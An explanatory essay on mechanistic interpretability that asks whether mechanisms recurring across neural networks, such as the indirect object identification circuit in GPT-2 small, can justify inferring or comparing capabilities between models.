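# Whether recurring mechanisms justify comparing capabilities across different models

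## Features, circuits, capabilities and the claim that mechanisms recur

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains the behavior of neural networks by working out the computations inside them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters from data, so a network's engineers know how it learned but generally not what it computes. Researchers have analyzed parts of many networks, and they keep finding similar structures in separately trained ones.

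Recurring mechanisms interest people who compare AI systems because testing what a model can do takes many prompts, and a badly chosen set can miss an ability altogether. If an ability always came with a recognizable mechanism, an evaluator could look for the mechanism instead and infer from its presence or absence whether a model has the ability. Whether this reasoning works depends a good deal on what "mechanism" and "capability" mean. Researchers define a mechanism by what happens inside a network and a capability by what the network would do.

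### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

At each position in the text the network keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token at that position, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

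stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the parts only ever add to the stream, a researcher can separate out what each of them contributed.

Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. A head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds to the stream a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted positions. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when it gives that word a high weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the information at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can switch off or edit. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads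 each, which is tiny by present standards.

A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. For example, a feature might represent that a name has already occurred in the sentence. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation changes the model's behavior accordingly. Many features act like directions in the space of activations, so adding more of the direction strengthens the concept's influence on the output. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Comparing models is harder because finding one direction for, say, refusing a request does not rule out that the model also represents refusal in other ways.

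A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behavior on some task. The mechanism is the organized computation that the circuit carries out. The two are easy to confuse because researchers usually describe a mechanism by drawing a circuit. But the same mechanism can run on different attention heads in different networks, and more than one circuit can fit the evidence within a single network.

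### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

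Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads attend to the other name instead and copy it to the output. To check that name movers copy, the researchers simulated a head attending perfectly to a single name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

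Among the remaining heads, induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route, with help from previous-token heads. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers do almost nothing until researchers disable the regular name movers, and then take over their role.

### Ablation, patching and what they establish

Watching a head attend to "Mary" does not prove that the model uses that head. For that, researchers intervene.

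Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher first runs the model on many IOI prompts and records the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. In GPT-2 small it averages 3.56. The researcher then replaces the output of one head with a fixed value, runs the prompts again, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Using zero as the fixed value is arbitrary and can break things unrelated to the task, because later layers may rely on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that names are present but removes the information that one of them is repeated.

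Activation patching makes a more specific swap. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John", and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with its stored value from the corrupted run.
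4. Subtract the logit difference in the patched run from the logit difference in the clean run.

A large result means the head carried information about who was giving the drink, because that is the only difference between the two prompts. Path patching limits the swap to the connection between two components. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the output to the name movers, and then to the heads that control them.

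The same interventions apply to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it degrades the behavior. It is sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit runs on corrupted activations. Both are matters of degree, and Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behavior. Necessity is especially hard to establish when a network has backups. Disabling a name mover head may change the behavior little, even though that head was producing the behavior until then. The IOI circuit fails the hardest of the tests Wang and colleagues devised for it.

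Necessity and sufficiency are also relative to one network. If ablating the name movers ruins GPT-2 small's performance, then GPT-2 small depends on them, but another network might not. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running while they tested whether their 26 heads were sufficient, and when they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the circuit suffices when GPT-2 small's MLP blocks are running, and another network may not have equivalent ones.

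### What it is for a model to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by adapting an old analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as the prompt's wording and the settings for sampling an answer, under which the model's output is reliably correct across the relevant questions whenever it is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained this way, and doesn't imply will or intention.

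One behavioral test for a capability is whether a model's answer changes only when the correct answer does. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change to 58 when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to always output 57 also gets the original sum right, but it fails when the numbers change, so its first answer was not evidence that it can add. The same test applies to indirect object identification (IOI), where a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer should switch from Mary to John when Mary becomes the giver, but not when the store becomes a park.

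The conditional form is useful for describing the effects of safety training, which makes models produce hate speech far less often, though the right prompt can still elicit it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such training mostly changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech and leaves intact what it could produce if it tried.

This definition concerns questions, conditions and outputs rather than any particular mechanism, so two models that meet it through different internal processes both have the capability. Harding and Sharadin even accept that a rule of thumb that gave the right answer in every case would amount to the ability. But behavior alone may not settle what an output is directed at, and they allow that settling this can require interventions on the model's internal representations. This concession is fairly important for comparing models, because it means a mechanism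 can be evidence that a correct answer was no accident without being part of the capability.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that treating an average benchmark score as a measure of capability already assumes a theory, usually one from the early days of educational testing: observed score = true score + random error, where the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. Other theories weight the questions by difficulty and by how well they separate strong from weak test-takers, and can then assign different abilities to two models with identical accuracy. Random error is also a poor assumption for language models, because a change of phrasing or settings can shift their performance systematically.

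GPT-2 small has received very different scores on the same task, even though the model and its attention heads were the same. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name on 99.3% of their prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The two figures probably measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a prompt as correct when "Mary" scored higher than "John". The right name received an average probability of only 49%, so requiring "Mary" to beat every other word in the vocabulary would give a lower figure. Different prompts may also explain part of the gap.

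Using identical prompts to compare two models may be unfair, because a wording that suits one may handicap the other. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best, provided that it is attempting the task.

### The universality hypothesis

The claim that mechanisms recur is called the universality hypothesis. It holds that networks that learn similar tasks from similar data form similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. The strong form holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The weak form holds only that common principles underlie the solutions, while each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between convergence on shared representations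 (strong) and on shared algorithms (weak).

Clock arithmetic illustrates the difference. Suppose a network learns to add whole numbers, starting again from 0 after 112. One way to do this is to turn each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and then add the angles. For each candidate answer *c*, the network computes the score 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. Any *k* from 1 to 56 works, and a network can add the scores from several values of *k*, since they all peak at the correct answer.

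Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of a general algorithm for combining the elements of any finite group, a mathematical structure of which clock arithmetic is a simple example. They trained small networks on several groups and repeatedly found the general algorithm. But the networks varied from one training run to the next in which representations they used (in the clock example, which values of *k*), how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. The networks therefore share a mechanism when described by their algorithm, but often not when described by their features. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

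Later assessments have mostly agreed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) found support for the weak form only, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) called the results on circuits mixed. Some evidence does favor shared representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that representations tend to grow more alike as models become larger and better, but adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

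### Three mechanisms that recur

Induction heads are probably the most familiar case. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and raises its score. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the claim of universality from features to circuits based on these heads. Successor heads find an item in an ordered series and raise the score of the next one, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or 12 after 11.

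The IOI mechanism also recurs across model sizes and stages of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied it in Pythia, a family of open models that share an architecture and a training dataset but differ in size. They worked out the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much of the relevant effect ran through each step of the algorithm in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and at many points in training. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The steps of the algorithm stayed important even when the heads that carried them out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion.

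The match was not perfect. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger models did. Heads that lower the score of repeated words help the Pythia models find the right name but hinder GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All but the weakest Pythia model ended training at about the same level on these tasks, so the study shows a shared mechanism in models that perform about equally and provides little evidence about models that differ in skill.

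### Three inferences

Suppose researchers have found the IOI mechanism in model A and know from testing that A can do the task. They then look inside model B.

If B also contains the mechanism, they may conclude that B has the capability. This follows only if the mechanism is sufficient in B, given everything else B contains, including how it represents names, its MLP blocks, and any heads that push against the right answer. A sufficiency test on A does not cover these parts of B.

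If model B lacks a mechanism that supports a capability in model A, researchers may conclude that B lacks the capability too. This inference requires the capability to depend on the same mechanism in both models, so it fails if B uses a different algorithm. It can fail even when inferring the capability from the mechanism's presence is sound, because every model with the mechanism might have the capability while many models without it do too. Inferences from absence matter especially to safety evaluators, because behavioral tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that there is none. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the main uses of mechanistic methods.

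Finally, B may have *more* of the mechanism than A, and the researchers may conclude that B is better at the task. That conclusion requires a scale for the mechanism, a scale for the capability, and a relation between the two that is the same in both models. Even the scale for the mechanism is hard to choose. Tigges and colleagues found that the measured strength of successor heads declined late in training while performance on the task that uses them held steady. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the function, each with a greater effect on the output. If so, the model would have more of the mechanism earlier in training when measured by the number of heads, but more of it later when measured by the effect of each head.

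## Why a shared mechanism could be evidence of a shared capability

There are two main arguments for inferring a capability from a mechanism. One is that a mechanism determines how a model handles untested inputs. The other is that a hard task may have so few workable solutions that every model able to do it ends up with much the same mechanism.

### Untested inputs

A capability covers far more inputs than any test does. Clock arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 112 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. If a network gets 200 of them right, it may be able to add, or it may have memorized those answers. If a researcher then finds that the network adds angles, a method that works for all 12,769 sums, the researcher can expect it to get the other 12,569 right too, provided that it carries out the method accurately. The researcher couldn't expect this if the network had memorized its answers.

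*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples and then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls during the change, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced the stored answers. A test made up of training examples would miss the change, because the network answers those correctly both before and after it. Researchers can test a toy network trained on arithmetic with sums they held back from training, but it is much harder to know which questions are new to a language model trained on a large part of the web.

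Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers should evaluate models by their mechanisms as well as their outputs. Two models can behave identically on a benchmark while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. One example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In popular datasets for this task, models could often predict the right label from only one of the two sentences, so a high score did not require comparing them. But later work found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use this shortcut, even when the data allow it. Examining a model's mechanism might show whether it uses the shortcut, which its score alone cannot.

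If two models get the same score on a test by the same mechanism, an evaluator can expect them to succeed and fail on roughly the same new inputs. If their mechanisms differ, they may diverge on inputs the test didn't cover, which is a good reason to consider mechanisms when comparing models. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a related point about kinds, that we can generalize from one instance to another only if they work in the same way.

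However, the argument requires a description of the mechanism that also holds for new inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that has to choose a gender for the doctor when translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. A single neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form. In the imagined training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the neuron might be detecting either doctors or men. Both descriptions fit every training example, and ablating the neuron on those examples would not show which is correct. The descriptions differ only on inputs such as a sentence about a female doctor, where an evaluator would want to predict the model's behavior.

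Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in a model's activations on chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalize when the same model read web text. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behavior before it counts as an evaluation, and they judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. Those families do not include circuit analysis by patching, and they think causal methods tend to produce more testable hypotheses than, for example, pictures of where a model attends. But even causal methods often identify features that affect several behaviors at once, or that change a behavior for some inputs and not for similar ones.

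How far a researcher can generalize also depends on the kind of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of internal structure. At the lowest level, a feature connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the second level, links between features represent particular facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest level, a circuit captures a rule that connects many facts, as the clock method does for sums.

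Their main example of a feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. To check that the model uses the feature, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who finds such a feature in another model can reasonably expect that model to recognize an unfamiliar description of the bridge. They cannot conclude that the model knows when the bridge opened, because that requires a link between features, or that it can calculate the tension in the cables.

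Finding a general mechanism also does not show that the model always uses it. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorized text and rough heuristics in the same model, so a model could contain a circuit for addition and still answer common sums from memory. This affects how well the model scores more than whether it has the capability. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a working circuit is evidence of the capability if some prompt can make the model use it.

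### Few solutions to hard tasks

A mechanism can support predictions about one model without revealing much about others. Comparing models would be easier if we knew that models with the same capability tend to have the same mechanism. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued for this in 2024 with what they call the contravariance principle. Among networks of a fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. For example, a network could tell daytime photographs from nighttime ones by their average brightness, the color of the sky, or whether the street lamps are on. None of these would help much in naming a thousand kinds of object.

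Cao and Yamins did not formally define "hard" or "few". Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version for networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple function to each sum. One such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling.

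Weak alignment is normally a much looser condition, since a linear map can mix all the units together. But Yamins and Nayebi show that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers, the units that the task makes use of must match individually at the earlier one. The reason is that ReLU puts a kink in each unit's response at zero, and a linear map of this kind cannot remove a kink. If the units did not match, the two networks would have kinks in different places, and no linear map could then relate their next layers. The result is a lower bound:

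share of A's units that match units in B ≥ *m*/*d*

Here *d* is the number of units in A's layer, and *m* is the smallest number of units that a network of this design needs in that layer to do the task to a given accuracy. A hard task is one with a large *m*. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80% of the units match. A second set of theorems shows that when two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, the alignment spreads back through all the earlier layers.

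The bound depends heavily on the networks being minimal, meaning they have few spare units. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still requires only 80, the guarantee falls to 8%. Large language models probably have much spare capacity for most individual tasks, and even GPT-2 small has room for backup name movers. Transformers also contain attention heads, which the networks in these theorems lack.

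Tigges and colleagues suspect that harder tasks allow *more* algorithms, so it is also doubtful that tasks people find hard leave few solutions. The two views are compatible because tasks can be hard in different ways. Adding requirements to a task rules out solutions if the network stays the same size. But a task with many steps can be divided up in more ways, and a network with spare capacity can use any of them.

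Even if convergence is common, it does not establish that a network with the shared mechanism has the capability. The theorems show that two networks that both solve the task are alike inside. If that holds for all capable networks, then a network without the mechanism lacks the capability, but incapable networks might have the mechanism too.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim of convergence, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different designs and one learns from text and the other from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and images are two kinds of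 shadow, and a good enough model would recover the reality that produces both.

The main evidence is that more capable models represent the same items in more similar ways. One way to measure this similarity is to list the items nearest to a given item in each model's activation space and count how many appear on both lists. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can rise simply because networks become wider or deeper. They used permutations to work out what each measure would give by chance, and calibrated the scores accordingly. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained, including between text and image models, but agreement about the distances between neighbors did not. For instance,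 two models might both place pictures of other dogs nearest to a beagle but differ in how much farther away they place cats.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that agreement about neighbors still increases with scale after the correction, so something seems to converge. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models is limited to the nearest-neighbor measure. This is a weakness because that link is the part of the hypothesis most relevant to comparing capabilities.

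Other critics accept that representations are similar but question the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to the target Huh and colleagues describe, a probability distribution over events in the world, because that target isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. An internal state that responds to dogs and to some wolves might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or wolf" and always be right. Measures based on correlations cannot distinguish these cases, so two models could score as similar without representing the same thing.

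Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, named after the biological term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. They propose that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they share constraints such as training data, architecture and goals, and that there need not be a single best representation for all systems to approach. They therefore expect the remaining differences between systems to be systematic, whereas on the Platonic view these should mostly be errors and noise. Some differences clearly are systematic. For example, most conventionally trained vision models rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do when recognizing objects.

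The rival explanation is in some ways more useful to an evaluator, because it gives a rough idea of when to expect convergence. Two language models with similar designs and training data should have more in common than a language model and a vision model. But the similarity may then come from the shared data, whether or not the models learned to do the same things with it. These similarity measures don't track how later parts of a network use a representation, so two models could match on every neighbor and still use the information differently.

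### Shared structure in untrained networks

The main objection to the convergence argument is that structure might recur because of the inputs and the architecture, rather than anything the networks have learned to do. Researchers can test this by looking for the same structure in untrained networks with random parameters.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, included such a test in a study of 162 vision models. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and proceeded as follows:

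1. They recorded each model's activations for every photograph in its penultimate layer, the one just before the output.
2. They computed how similar each pair of photographs was to that model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might give high weights to pictures of food.
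4. They paired each dimension with one dimension of another model, and measured the agreement *s* as the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights.
5. They corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs 1,000 times and taking *a*, the level that 95% of the shuffled scores stayed below. The corrected score is (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or zero if that is negative.

The universality of a dimension is its average corrected score across all the other models. If *s* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, the corrected score is 0.375. Among the 8,100 dimensions from the 162 models, universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Separate runs of the procedure on the same model typically agreed only to 0.84, so 0.54 is fairly high.

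The most universal dimensions were also the easiest to interpret. Human raters found that 80% of them grouped photographs by a shared concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance, but saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. This looks like good evidence that vision models converge on meaningful features. The same procedure was then run on untrained versions of all 79 distinct architectures in the set, as well as on image pixels and random noise.

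| What the researchers scored | What they compared it with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Other trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |

Untrained networks agreed with each other about as much as trained networks did. They had learned nothing, so their agreement must have come from processing the same photographs through broadly similar designs. An evaluator who took a high score as a sign of shared ability would have attributed that ability to 79 networks that cannot recognize anything.

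But the untrained networks did not share the same dimensions as the trained ones. The score between the two groups was only 0.047, slightly above the level for random noise. Training evidently replaces one kind of shared structure with another, so the agreement among untrained networks does not show that the recurring features of trained models were there from the start. The pixel score also suggests that trained models do more than reproduce the strongest patterns in the images. However, the researchers compared the pixels only with trained models, so the score does not show how much of the untrained networks' agreement came from those patterns.

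The two kinds of shared structure also differed in how well they predicted biological vision. The researchers used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. Trained models with more universal dimensions made better predictions (a correlation of 0.74), but this relationship was nearly absent among untrained models (0.06). On average, trained models' predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.355, compared with 0.162 for untrained models.

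Trained and untrained models differed less clearly in how well they predicted human judgments. When people chose the odd one out of three photographs, trained models predicted the choice 43.8% of the time and untrained models 35.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Among the untrained models, those with more universal dimensions tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.67. Some agreement with people can apparently come from the architecture and the images, so agreement is not a reliable sign that a network learned its structure.

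The study also gives little reason to use universality as a measure of skill. Across the 101 models with a reported accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, the rank correlation between accuracy and average universality was −0.04, so a model can evidently share a lot with other models without being especially accurate. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, which fits the idea that tasks shape what networks share.

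These dimensions describe which photographs a model treats as similar, but the study did not test whether the model's answers depend on them. The objection probably applies less to circuits such as the one for indirect object identification, because an untrained network could find and copy the right name only by chance. Even so, the study shows that finding the same structure in several capable models is not enough to establish a shared capability, and that researchers also need to know how often the structure appears in models that lack the capability.

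### The mechanism as a diagnostic test

A medical test is useful if it gives a positive result more often in people who have the disease than in people who don't. We can treat a mechanism in the same way, as a test for a capability. Let *C* mean that a model has the capability and *M* that it contains the mechanism. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is capable once a researcher has found the mechanism:

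P(*C* given *M*) = P(*M* given *C*) × P(*C*) / [P(*M* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*M* given not *C*) × P(not *C*)]

P(*C*) is the prior, the probability of the capability before anyone looks inside the model. Suppose it is 0.5, so that 100 out of 200 models have the capability. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that the mechanism appears in 40 of 100 capable models and 5 of 100 incapable ones. A model that contains it then has a 40/45 = 0.89 chance of being capable. The mechanism is missing from 60 capable models and 95 incapable ones, so a model without it still has a 60/155 = 0.39 chance.

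Now suppose the mechanism appears in 95% of capable models and 80% of incapable ones. A model that contains it has a 95/175 = 0.54 chance of being capable, barely above the 0.50 chance before the search. A model without it has only a 5/25 = 0.20 chance.

| | Share of capable models with the mechanism | Share of incapable models with the mechanism | Probability of capability if found | Probability of capability if missing |
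|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several mechanisms produce the skill | 40% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| The mechanism also serves other tasks | 95% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The 40% figure illustrates multiple realizability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same skill. Most of the capable models here do the task some other way, so lacking this mechanism is only weak evidence that a model can't do the task. Having it is still strong evidence that a model can, because incapable models rarely have it.

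The 80% figure illustrates component reuse. Most incapable models contain the mechanism because its parts are useful for something else, so finding it is weak evidence of this capability. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they infer what someone is thinking from which brain area is active. Structure that comes from the architecture and the inputs would also be weak evidence, since incapable models would have it too.

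The convergence argument is a reason to think that a high share of capable models have the mechanism. If so, lacking the mechanism is evidence that a model lacks the capability, but having it is strong evidence of the capability only if few incapable models have it too. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the share among capable models to the share among incapable ones, which is 8 in the top row of the table and about 1.2 in the bottom row.

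An imperfect search can weaken the inference from not finding a mechanism more than the inference from finding it. Suppose that researchers miss the mechanism in half of the models that contain it, whether or not those models are capable, and never report it where it is absent. Both shares in the bottom row are then halved, to 47.5% and 40%. Their ratio stays the same, so finding the mechanism is equally strong evidence of capability. But when researchers don't find it, the probability that the model is capable is 0.47 instead of 0.20. An evaluator who wants to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability therefore needs both a mechanism that nearly all capable models share and a search that rarely misses it.

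The prior matters too. If only 10% of models have the capability, finding the mechanism in the top row raises the probability to 0.47, so even a fairly specific mechanism doesn't settle whether a model has the capability. Ordinary testing will often give an evaluator a better prior than this. Among models that have already passed a benchmark, for instance, the remaining question may be how many used a shortcut, and the relevant comparison is then between models that pass with the general skill and models that pass without it.

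To estimate what share of capable models and what share of incapable models have the mechanism, researchers would have to search for it in many models already known to succeed or fail at the task. Studies of recurring circuits, such as the one by Tigges and colleagues, mostly cover capable models, so the share among incapable models is almost unknown.

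## How to tell that two models contain the same mechanism

To count how many capable and incapable models share a mechanism, researchers need a way to decide whether mechanisms found in different models are the same. The parts of separately trained models have no fixed correspondence, so researchers can't simply list the parts of each circuit and see how many appear on both lists. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the third head in a layer to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

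Overlap between two circuits is well defined when both come from the same model, because the heads and parameters are the same in both analyses. If two analyses of the same model can still produce circuits that barely overlap, low overlap is poor evidence of different mechanisms in any other comparison.

### Two accurate circuits with few shared connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They described circuits by their edges, meaning the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of these. The search assigns each edge a probability of being kept, then adjusts all the probabilities to reduce a loss with four terms:

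loss = fidelity + *a* × sparsity + *b* × completeness + *c* × overlap

The fidelity term is small when the kept edges produce the right name on their own. The sparsity term is the expected share of edges kept, and the completeness term is small when the other edges fail at the task. The overlap term penalizes edges that an earlier search selected, which pushes each new search away from previous results. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term matters, and the model's own parameters never change.

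To test a subgraph, the researchers set the signal to zero on every edge outside it. This is stricter than letting the rest of the model run on corrupted activations, as Wang and colleagues did. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

The search produced one subgraph with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and both scored 100%. They shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. That overlap is very small, though roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On other grammar and code tasks, pairs of subgraphs scored above 91% with overlaps of 5 to 11%.

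Chen and colleagues conclude that several structurally different mechanisms for the same task coexist in a model, so a capability doesn't correspond to a single circuit. They argue that these mechanisms are all active whenever the model runs normally, unlike the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Finding a mechanism or constructing one

An optimized search over 32,500 edges might reveal mechanisms the model uses, or it might assemble working subgraphs from parts the model normally uses differently. Chen and colleagues' results contain evidence for both.

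Removing only the first subgraph from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below guessing. The model still contained all of the second subgraph except the 96 edges that the two share. If the second subgraph did the task independently in the normal model, the model should still have been able to do it. Either some of the shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or the second subgraph works only when the search has turned off the edges around it. Neither possibility fits well with the subgraphs being two independent mechanisms.

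There is some evidence of a common core. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph appeared in all 20. Each subgraph kept only about 3% of the model's edges, so the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 by luck is practically zero. A subgraph made of only the 11 shared edges scored above 90%, and the researchers found three edges that scored 86.7% by themselves.

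They argue that even these three edges are not essential, because removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. However, removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three and searched again, they found no subgraph that scored above 80% on the whole task. They did find accurate ones after dividing the prompts by the order of the names, but this makes the task much easier. If the sentence always begins "When Mary and John" and John is always the giver, the answer is always the first name, so a subgraph could succeed without detecting that a name is repeated.

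The three-edge subgraph also suggests how a search could construct a mechanism. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head in the eleventh layer to the output. The edge into the head supplies the information the head copies but not the information that determines where it attends, so the head has to attend equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of a name it attends to. With equal attention, it would lower the score of a repeated name more than that of a name that occurs once, so "Mary" would score higher than "John". If this explanation is right, the subgraph solves the task by crudely counting how often each name occurs. In the intact model, the same head attends selectively and makes the right answer less likely.

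The number of acceptable subgraphs also depends on how much of the model's behavior they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning. When a subgraph only had to do well on the task, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%.

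They also prove that, under certain assumptions, accurate circuits with little overlap must exist. The edges' contributions to the output roughly add up, and a large model has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets have nearly the same total. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, small differences between the totals don't change the model's answer. This explains why accurate circuits are plentiful without assuming that each one carries out an organized computation that the model relies on.

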